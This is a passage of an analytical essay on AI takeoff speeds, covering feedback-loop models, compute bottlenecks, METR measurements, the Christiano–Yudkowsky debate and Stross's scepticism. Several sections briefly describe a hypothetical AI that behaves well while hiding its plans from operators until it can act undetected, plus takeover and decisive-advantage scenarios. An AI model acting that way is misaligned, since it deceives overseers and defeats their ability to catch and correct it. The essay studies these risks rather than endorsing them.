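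Even if r is below 1, handing research over to AI can give progress a large one-off boost. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, "and we can't handle that". Suppose r is 0.8 and automation cuts the doubling time for software from twelve months to four. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, but the doubling time doesn't return to twelve months for three and a half years, and by then software is about eighty times better.

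One way to estimate r is from past research. When progress is steady, software doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. If a company's effort doubles in a year while its software doubles 1.25 times, its r is 1.25. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher and forecaster, and colleagues used this method in 2024 and found that r might well be above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. It is hard to decide what counts as effort, because over the same years AI companies hired more people and also gave them far more computers.

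### Work that cannot be sped up

The derivation assumes that AI takes over all the work. If AI can speed up only nine tenths of it, the work as a whole can get at most ten times faster, as in Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks.

The ceiling is higher if extra fast work can partly make up for a shortage of slow work. Economists describe this with a parameter, ρ, and the ceiling is the fixed share of the work raised to the power 1/ρ. If a tenth of the work is fixed, ρ = −1 gives the tenfold limit, and Davidson's value of −0.5 gives a hundredfold limit. If half is fixed, the limits are twofold and fourfold.

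The share of tasks that only people can do can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI progress as both reducing this share and making AI labour cheaper. When the share falls from a tenth to a twentieth, the ceiling rises from tenfold to twentyfold. If the ceiling rises quickly enough, the loop can keep running. But the model covers only AI labour replacing human labour and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the tighter limit.

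*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three uses of computing power: running experiments, running the AI researchers, and training the next model. A shortage in any of them can weaken the feedback loop. Experiments are the most disputed of the three. AI researchers test ideas mostly by training models with them, and greater intelligence doesn't shorten a training run.

Cleverness helps researchers choose which experiments to run. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a simple formula for this benefit. If one idea in ten works, a researcher who recognises a good idea 10% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds in 19% of tests. One who recognises a good idea 90% of the time succeeds in 91%, and so progresses 4.8 times as fast. If half of all ideas work, the advantage drops to 1.7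 times. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always picked a good idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster. AI research is digital, which puts it nearer the fast end, though a large training run can still take months.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) come nearest to a direct measurement in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which examines whether computing power and research labour can replace each other. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly companies change their mix of the two when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing power, and an explosion needs only r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, and with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 the explosion fails once computing power has a weight of more than a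 fifth in research. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power eventually limits progress, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that unlikely case, a constant human staff could set off an explosion without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which came to 27 company-years. They estimated σ in two ways:

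- With total computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, so labour and computing power replace each other easily. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it.
- With the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models as the input, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages.

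The same companies and the same years support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training, a ratio that came from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They note that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much. In their model, how well people extrapolate from small experiments to large ones doesn't matter as long as that skill stays constant. If AI were much better at extrapolating than people are, the need for large experiments would shrink and so would the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude from the limited evidence that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest models, but nobody knows whether they must.

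### What the companies' own research shows

The best-known measurements of AI's ability to do this work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of roughly an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

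Forecasters have struggled to keep up with this measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the guess much too conservative. The November figure is not far above 24 hours, although METR had changed the tasks in between. Cotra had also noted that the error bars on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

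*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR's human testers sometimes failed a task, and for some tasks METR had only an estimate of how long a person would need. Allowing for these uncertainties changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

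*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam reports that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw in its own research and 41 times longer than Google's, and that the gap has been growing. Real research is messier than a test with a clear instruction and a clear score, which is a strong reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as "can replace a researcher for 27 hours".

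OpenAI's figures are uneven in the same way. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and repeated the goal of a full automated researcher by March 2028. It also said that overall progress would probably not keep pace with OpenAI's measures of coding and experiments. In the more detailed November results reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

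A company's AI agents can do a lot of work while its research speeds up only slightly. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree, and the condition is doubtful because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

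METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the main result, that AI may be roughly doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. METR says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimated speed-up, which is the most important number in the debate.

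Davidson took the assessment seriously and reconsidered each link in the loop. The link from more capable AI to more research labour looked far stronger, because the gain in labour was much larger than Davidson had expected. The link from labour to total research effort looked only a little stronger. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without a matching acceleration in computing power, which Davidson thinks rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. The doubling does count against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing. But if half of research depends on fixed computing power and ρ is −0.5, extra labour can speed up research by at most fourfold, which is consistent with a twofold gain. The last link, from effort to better AI, also looked slightly stronger. Davidson now expects fully automated AI research much earlier, but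 considers it only moderately more likely that an explosion would follow, and writes that it "still could go either way".

Part of the recent acceleration may not come from the feedback loop. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Companies began around then to train models to reason at length, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. AI was doing very little AI research then. One good idea from human researchers can evidently speed up progress as much as AI has at Anthropic by METR's estimate, so faster progress is weak evidence about r.

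Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years. At about the same time, Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on X that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that people tend to overestimate the figure. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports both statements in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They strengthen the case for a software explosion, because they show that software can do a lot without ever larger training runs. But McCandlish's figure leaves out the runs that researchers used to find the better algorithms, so improving software may still require ever more experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource"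 for AI research.

### Solving problems and choosing them

AI does best where a computer can check the answer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is real research on the sort of problem people would most like automated researchers to solve, but each fault came with a score, so an agent could try something, check the score and try again.

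Research also involves deciding which problem deserves six months of work, and models have done much worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 60% about 3% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

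The year's most famous success came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that AI can do more than recombine what people already know how to do. But mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that this problem was worth solving, and a proof could be checked in Lean without running an experiment. AI research has neither advantage in full. Researchers can test whether a new model is better, but the tests are expensive, and a model built on a bad idea can still score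 well.

The gap matters less if a company can pursue both proposals in every pair instead of choosing between them. Millions of cheap AI researchers could do the work, but the company would also need enough computing power to test both proposals, so the experiment bottleneck still applies. If experiments are scarce, poor choices slow the loop.

The speed of progress in mathematics was nevertheless a major reason why the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 20% chance of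 an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

These forecasts are closer than they look. Full automation requires more than expert-level ability, so someone who expects it in 2040 could still expect brilliant AI scientists long before then. But the forecasts do still disagree. Patel assumes that AI's progress in mathematics will carry over to AI development. The evidence on judgement makes that a bold assumption for 2028, although doubts about AI in mathematics proved wrong within a year.

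### What would settle it, and what a wait would do

In principle, researchers could use a simple test to find out whether r is above or below 1. They would keep computing power fixed, let AI do nearly all of the research, and record how long each doubling of software quality takes. r is above 1 if the doubling times keep getting shorter, and below 1 if they get longer while the supply of AI labour keeps growing. AI must already be doing nearly all of the work, because progress also speeds up while AI is taking over the tasks, whatever the value of r.

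No company will freeze its computing power for an experiment, so in practice analysts have to subtract the effect of its growth. They also have to wait several doublings for a clear result. After one doubling, research is 15% faster if r = 1.25 and 16% slower if r = 0.8, a difference that a single lucky idea could hide. After four doublings, research is 74% faster in the first case and only half as fast in the second, but by then the software is already sixteen times better than when the test began.

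Some findings would be informative sooner. The main argument for a low r would weaken if AI agents learned to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, or if progress held up at a company whose supply of new chips had slowed. If a company doubled its AI labour and progress did not speed up while its agents waited for chips, that would show that chips were the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

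AI companies hold most of the relevant records. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator, and suggest that governments revise their plans if AI takes over more than half of that research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. The division of computing power would help most in estimating r. The share of research done by AI could reach 95% even at a company whose progress was slowing down.

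How we measure "better software" matters just as much. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan objected that this misses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. An estimate of r based on pretraining loss alone would have missed that improvement.

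Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would regulate the feedback loop before r is known. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law requiring a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. During the wait, evaluators would look for faults that the model could otherwise pass on to its successor.

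A wait of this kind leaves r unchanged but adds a fixed delay to every turn of the loop. Suppose r = 1.25, the first doubling takes one year, each doubling is a new model, and research stops during a 75-day wait for each one. The first ten doublings then take 7.6 years instead of 5.8, and the next ten take 3.5 years instead of 1.4. The wait matters little while progress is slow but becomes the main limit once progress is very fast, because it allows no more than about five new models a year however quickly the machines work.

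The rule might already make a difference. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. If each was strong enough to count, the rule would have lengthened the gaps of one or two months between them.

The calculation makes the rule look more effective than it would be, because the previous model would keep doing research during the wait, and its ideas would make the next jump bigger. A company could also release a string of small improvements, none of them "much stronger" than the last, so the law would need a measure of strength that is hard to game. And a wait that binds only some developers gives the others two or three months to catch up in every generation, which is why Amodei wants it required by law rather than left to each company.

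## The slow take-off: years of visible upheaval first

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano proposed judging a take-off by what happens outside the companies that build AI, whereas models of the feedback loop describe how fast AI improves inside them. He defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow take-off but gave a fast one a chance of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

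Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing by less than 3% a year. The American economy recently grew at an annual rate of 4.3% for one quarter, which Axios called rapid in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. At that rate, it would double in about 16 years. Some of that growth came from companies building data centres, so it partly reflects spending on AI rather than what AI produces.

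Christiano's "slow" take-off would therefore be faster than anything in economic history. China's economy doubled about every seven years at its fastest, and the world economy has never come close to that. The word "slow" is also misleading because AI would have large effects earlier, with systems well short of superhuman already changing the economy. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth take-off may even finish sooner, because researchers would have useful AI to help them.

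The pattern is ordinary, although the speed would be unusual. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It finds one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, and a less certain one around the beginning of farming. Estimates for such early dates are very rough. The Industrial Revolution followed the usual pattern, so a fast take-off in Christiano's sense would be the first exception in about five thousand years.

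Smooth progress doesn't guarantee a slow take-off, however. An online exchange titled *a slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that people produce 1 unit a year and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI also produces 1 unit, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, so the total went from about 1 to 2. A little growth in human output completes the doubling, and the take-off is just slow enough to count. The same calculation gives different answers for other growth rates:

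| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | twice human output | 2.9-fold | slow |
| 3-fold | equal to human output | just under 2-fold | borderline |
| 4-fold | half of human output | 1.5-fold | fast |
| 5-fold | a third of human output | 1.3-fold | fast |

There is no sudden jump in the last row, but the economy still goes from fairly ordinary growth to doubling in a year without a four-year doubling in between. The time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, but it measures the length of tasks, not the value of what AI produces, so we can't use it to tell which row applies.

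### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best version, and is already useful. If many companies are competing, one will build and sell the worse version first. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could probably have spent $5 billion on a system that transformed several industries, and it would have been well worth the money. By the time the stronger system arrived, its owner's rivals would have systems almost as good.

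Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before AI is very good at improving AI, it should be mediocre at it. At some point AI would make the whole research effort twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. AI could overtake human researchers once it worked about as fast as they did, and he saw no reason why this should happen only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He thought a hard take-off would be very likely, however, if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

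Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021, in a written commentary and then in a live chat with Christiano. He first objected that a system with 95% of the final technology may not have even 10% of its effect. The Wright brothers' early prototypes, for example, didn't fly at all, and he knew of no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI that wanted to hide its plans would face a similar threshold. If it could conceal only 95% of its actions, its operators would still catch it, so it would have good reason to behave until it could conceal everything, and they would see nothing wrong until then.

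Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about chimpanzees. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities undiscovered for a long time, whereas companies want useful AI and would look for such improvements. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change in design can open up many fields at once.

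Christiano's reply is a good reason not to expect the same leap again, but it assumes that companies know where to look, which Yudkowsky doubted. He thought important inventions often begin as odd prototypes away from where most of the money is going, so one team can get far ahead before anyone else takes its approach seriously.

His other main objection was that laws and approval processes would limit how much AI could speed up the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, so an AI that did it in an hour would save very little of the time it takes to get one approved and into use. A perfect translation program would not remove legal barriers to immigration, and cheaper ways to build houses would do little good where new houses are illegal. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI that needed nobody's permission killed everyone. Christiano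 thought there was plenty of room for growth in factories, robots, solar panels and mining equipment, and doubted that every country would forbid it. Even if capabilities rose smoothly, slow adoption could keep the four-year doubling from happening in time.

### How often technology jumps

Both men used historical examples, which are easy to find for either side. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked at 38 technological trends and calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each new record represented. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

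Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic recent jump in performance. Explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best of them. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. People who followed both speed and range could have anticipated that jump.

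Some of the other jumps had little practical value. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that Grace's team knew of was about one mile. But the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took more than a week. But a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable stopped working after about a month.

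*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated 2020) found at least one large, clear jump in about a third of the trends it studied. It treats this share as an upper bound because it selected trends that seemed likely to jump. Nuño Sempere separately examined 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. He guessed that only about four of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

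Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, counting smaller and less certain ones, while all other measures averaged 0.7. The team found no jump of more than ten years in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition. Two trends are too few to settle much, and the image-recognition record was very short.

This evidence supports Christiano's view of world output, which combines so many products that a jump in one barely shows. It is less reassuring about particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving an overseer, because steady improvement could suddenly cross a threshold. Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends that sharply sped up or slowed down, fourteen did so at least once at the same time as a jump. So if AI does jump, there is a good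 chance that further rapid progress will soon follow.

### Danger before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers on that project and later an OpenAI employee, thinks output is a poor measure of take-off. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he focuses instead on the "point of no return", when people would lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This might come before the economy speeds up, because replacing much of the world's labour requires cheap AI, new factories and changes to many businesses. Influencing one government might require only a single very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

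A take-off could also count as slow by Christiano's definition even if the decisive change came suddenly and before the economic growth. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government combines a country's main computing centres and suddenly produces human-level AI. Each hour of its thought costs $10,000, so it does little for the economy at first, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles in four years and then in one, so the take-off meets Christiano's definition.

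Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still growing at roughly its old pace. A commenter on his essay pointed out that growth in Europe, especially Britain, had by then been unusually high for centuries, and Kokotajlo accepted much of this. The objection weakens his claim that economic figures gave no warning, but the warning was in regional figures, and Christiano's definition uses world output.

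Kokotajlo also doubts that there is enough time for a slow take-off. If world output first doubles in a single year in 2032, a preceding four-year doubling would have to begin by January 2028. Annual growth would therefore have to rise from roughly 3% to an average of 19% within about a year. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 leaves little time for that, and even Davidson's central estimate of about three years makes the timing tight. Kokotajlo therefore expects a fast take-off by Christiano's definition, and thinks recent progress has made it more likely.

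This argument assumes that very capable AI would double world output almost immediately. If construction, regulation and cautious customers delayed the one-year doubling until 2040, the economy would have time for a four-year doubling first. The barriers Yudkowsky described could then make a very fast take-off inside laboratories look slow in economic statistics.

### What the record favours so far

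Christiano's predictions about the usefulness of weaker systems have held up well. In 2021 he described OpenAI's programming assistant Codex as not yet useful, and predicted that such tools would improve step by step until they made coding much faster. The leading companies now routinely use coding agents. METR estimates that AI may be roughly doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, which would be close to the intermediate stage he predicted, though outsiders can't check the estimate.

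He also expected enormous investment in AI before any catastrophe, eventually reaching trillions of dollars, while Yudkowsky said that his own model more or less ruled this out. Investment has indeed grown enormously, which makes it harder for a small, unknown team to overtake everyone, although one of the large companies could still pull ahead.

On economic growth, Yudkowsky's view fits the evidence better so far. AI has made striking advances in mathematics and programming while growth has stayed within its usual range. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. That hasn't happened yet, but it still could. Slow growth also doesn't show that Yudkowsky is right to expect a catastrophe, since it is just as consistent with AI that spreads slowly and never becomes dangerous.

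The evidence on jumps is mixed. The time horizon has risen along a fairly steady exponential curve, as Christiano would expect. Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024, which looks more like the changes of pace in Grace's data than a single leap. But progress in mathematics has surprised people who expected gradual change. In a bet they recorded in early 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had thought it only about twice as likely as Christiano had.

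Christiano wrongly expected competitors to erode the high prices of Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies that depend on AI. Instead, Nvidia briefly became the world's most valuable company in 2024. Heavy investment by competitors does not always close a gap quickly, which matters for any argument that rivals will keep one AI project from getting too far ahead.

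Nothing observed so far shows whether take-off will be slow by Christiano's definition. He would be right if the economy doubled over four years before it first doubled in one, and wrong if the one-year doubling came first. A four-year doubling that began now would not finish until the end of 2030, and if AI never makes the economy grow that fast, neither will happen. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an AI can reliably hide its intentions or run all of AI research without people, the thresholds that most worried Yudkowsky.

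### How a slow take-off could end badly

Many people argue that no project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because technology rarely advances in jumps and rivals will be close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied that a smooth but very rapid rise could make an ordinary lead decisive. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. If a thirty-year lead would have let one country dominate the others during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough at that speed, and leads of a few months are common among AI developers.

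Christiano thought a company would struggle to turn such a lead into power. If it kept its best technology to itself, it would earn less than rivals who sold theirs, and would fall behind in computing power. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, it would already need to be a large part of the world economy. He thought a major state could much more plausibly pull ahead and win a war. Kokotajlo agreed that governments increased the danger, since they can fund a secret project by taxing everyone else's progress.

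A company can also sell the use of a model while keeping secret how it works, as Google has long done with its search engine. AI companies now do this routinely and keep some of their strongest models for internal use. That weakens Christiano's argument about money, though rivals can still copy a company's ideas and hire its staff.

The comparison with a country also overstates what a company could do, because a country thirty years ahead has better factories and weapons as well as better designs. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every older battleship outdated, but other countries with large shipyards soon built similar ones. Kokotajlo later found a serious flaw in one of his key arguments. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained the mistake, offered an improved version of the argument and advised against including the original essay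 in a collection of the year's best work. The danger is most plausible when a state already has the factories and armed forces to use a technical lead.

Competition could also do damage even if nobody wins. A slow take-off gives more companies and countries time to join in, and each may skip tests or give its systems more freedom because it would lose customers or military strength by waiting. Christiano has separately described how people could gradually lose control in this way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a way to prevent such a race in "AI 2040", which he discussed with Lawfare in 2026. In their plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence and make their AI research transparent to each other.

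### Time to notice mistakes

A continuous rise still has important safety advantages. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case, explaining a strategy that Sam Altman had described for OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Its two writers are from outside OpenAI, and neither fully accepts the case. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, its faults may appear while it is still too weak to cause a disaster. Researchers can study a real system instead of guessing about a future one, and can use it to help make the next one safe. Governments also get time to respond to what they see.

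The strategy's more controversial claim is that starting early makes a slow take-off more likely. If developers stop building larger models while chips keep improving, the world accumulates computing power that a later project could use all at once. The same could happen if only a few companies agreed to stop. On this view, a pause now could make the eventual take-off more sudden, and using up the available computing power gradually may be better.

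Whether that trade makes sense depends on how much more valuable time is during a take-off. One reader of the essay guessed that a six-month pause now would mean losing about three months later. Another thought a month during take-off was worth ten earlier ones for alignment research. If both are right, the pause is a bad trade, because it gains six months of ordinary time and loses the equivalent of thirty. With the same three-month loss, the pause would be worthwhile if later months were worth less than twice as much as earlier ones. Both figures are guesses, and the calculation leaves out anything governments might do with the extra time before take-off.

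Several readers also objected that companies can't simply choose a slow take-off, because its speed depends largely on the technology. A company that speeds up to avoid a later jump may get the early risks without the gradual rise it hoped for. Early faults serve as warnings only if people notice them and respond. An AI that behaved well until it could act without being caught would give very little warning.

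Yudkowsky doubted that people would respond well even to clear warnings, and pointed to Covid. The pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, so governments had time to prepare for each one. But in 2021, once rich countries had most of the vaccines they needed for themselves, they did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

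## Stross's serving hand: responsive machines without goals of their own

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would progress, but both expected AI developers to end up with machines far more capable than people. Charles Stross doubted that anyone would have a good reason to build such machines. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles*, Vinge's Singularity was the greatest influence on Stross's career, and the novel *Accelerando* (2005) is the fullest attempt in science fiction to depict what a Singularity would do to human life. Readers kept emailing Stross on the assumption that he looked forward to the event, so he wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* to correct them.

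The essay gives AI only a few paragraphs because it also covers uploading human minds to computers and the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. A week later, in a post quoted in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, Stross called the essay "a brief hit and run" on the Singularity. In the paragraphs on AI, he forecasts what people will buy and how fast AI will advance, and claims that the result will be safe. His forecast about what people will buy has held up best.

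### Why buyers would leave out the motives

Stross started from Vinge's programme, in which people reach superhuman AI gradually, by first building a machine equal to a human. If nobody builds the human-equivalent machine, the superhuman one doesn't follow. Stross thought human-equivalent AI unlikely because human intelligence grew out of human bodies. Evolution kept it because it helped primates survive, and what helps a primate is of little use to a machine, or to people who have paid a lot for a machine and want it to do work for them.

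These people want a computer that understands ordinary language and can take a hint, without having to spell out every instruction. They don't want it to sleep for a third of the day, be lazy or moody, or have "motivations of its own". Stross didn't want a self-driving car that argued about where to go, or a robot housekeeper that spent its time watching sport on television.

Ethical and legal problems would discourage even people who wanted to build a conscious machine. If a program is conscious, switching it off might be murder. One way to develop software is to generate many variants, delete the poor ones and breed from the rest, and Stross asked whether doing this to nearly conscious programs would be genocide. Society might restrict such research, as it restricts experiments on human embryos. Stross also didn't want software to be able to sue for financial support after its developers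 abandoned it.

Stross still saw a market for machines that do human-like tasks and respond to people's needs without any will of their own. He expected them to spread until they defined people's surroundings.

Stross's argument is weakest where it moves from human bodies to human-equivalent AI. "Human-equivalent" can mean able to do what people do, conscious, or driven by motives like ours. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to doubt that machines will have our motives, but little reason to doubt that they can do our work. One reader commented under the essay that Stross had considered only AI based on a human template, not whether self-improving AI was possible in general, though the reader thought self-improvement would be extremely hard. Stross agreed, and added that the brain might be so closely tuned to running "a shaved plains ape" that nobody could easily improve on a copy.

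Other critics rejected the template altogether. *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity* (Munkittrick, 2011) summarises the reply of Michael Anissimov, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human-level general intelligence need not work as ours does or come about in the same way. They were right about this. In an email interview at around the same time, Stross named milestones that would suggest human-level AI was near, including a good simulation of a human neuron together with a working model of how the brain operates, and a household robot that could clean a toilet. The AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis needed neither. It came from training on text, which contains a great deal of what people know but very little about how their bodies work.

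The same history supports Stross on consciousness. Another commenter raised the old idea that some tasks are "AI-complete", meaning that a machine can't do them without solving the whole problem of intelligence. If a machine had to be conscious to understand language, take hints, drive a car or play chess, customers who wanted those abilities would also get a machine with a will of its own. The commenter thought it increasingly unlikely that these tasks required consciousness, since machines had already done half of them without it. Language models have since done much more of the list, and nobody had to design consciousness into them.

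### A machine whose self is its user

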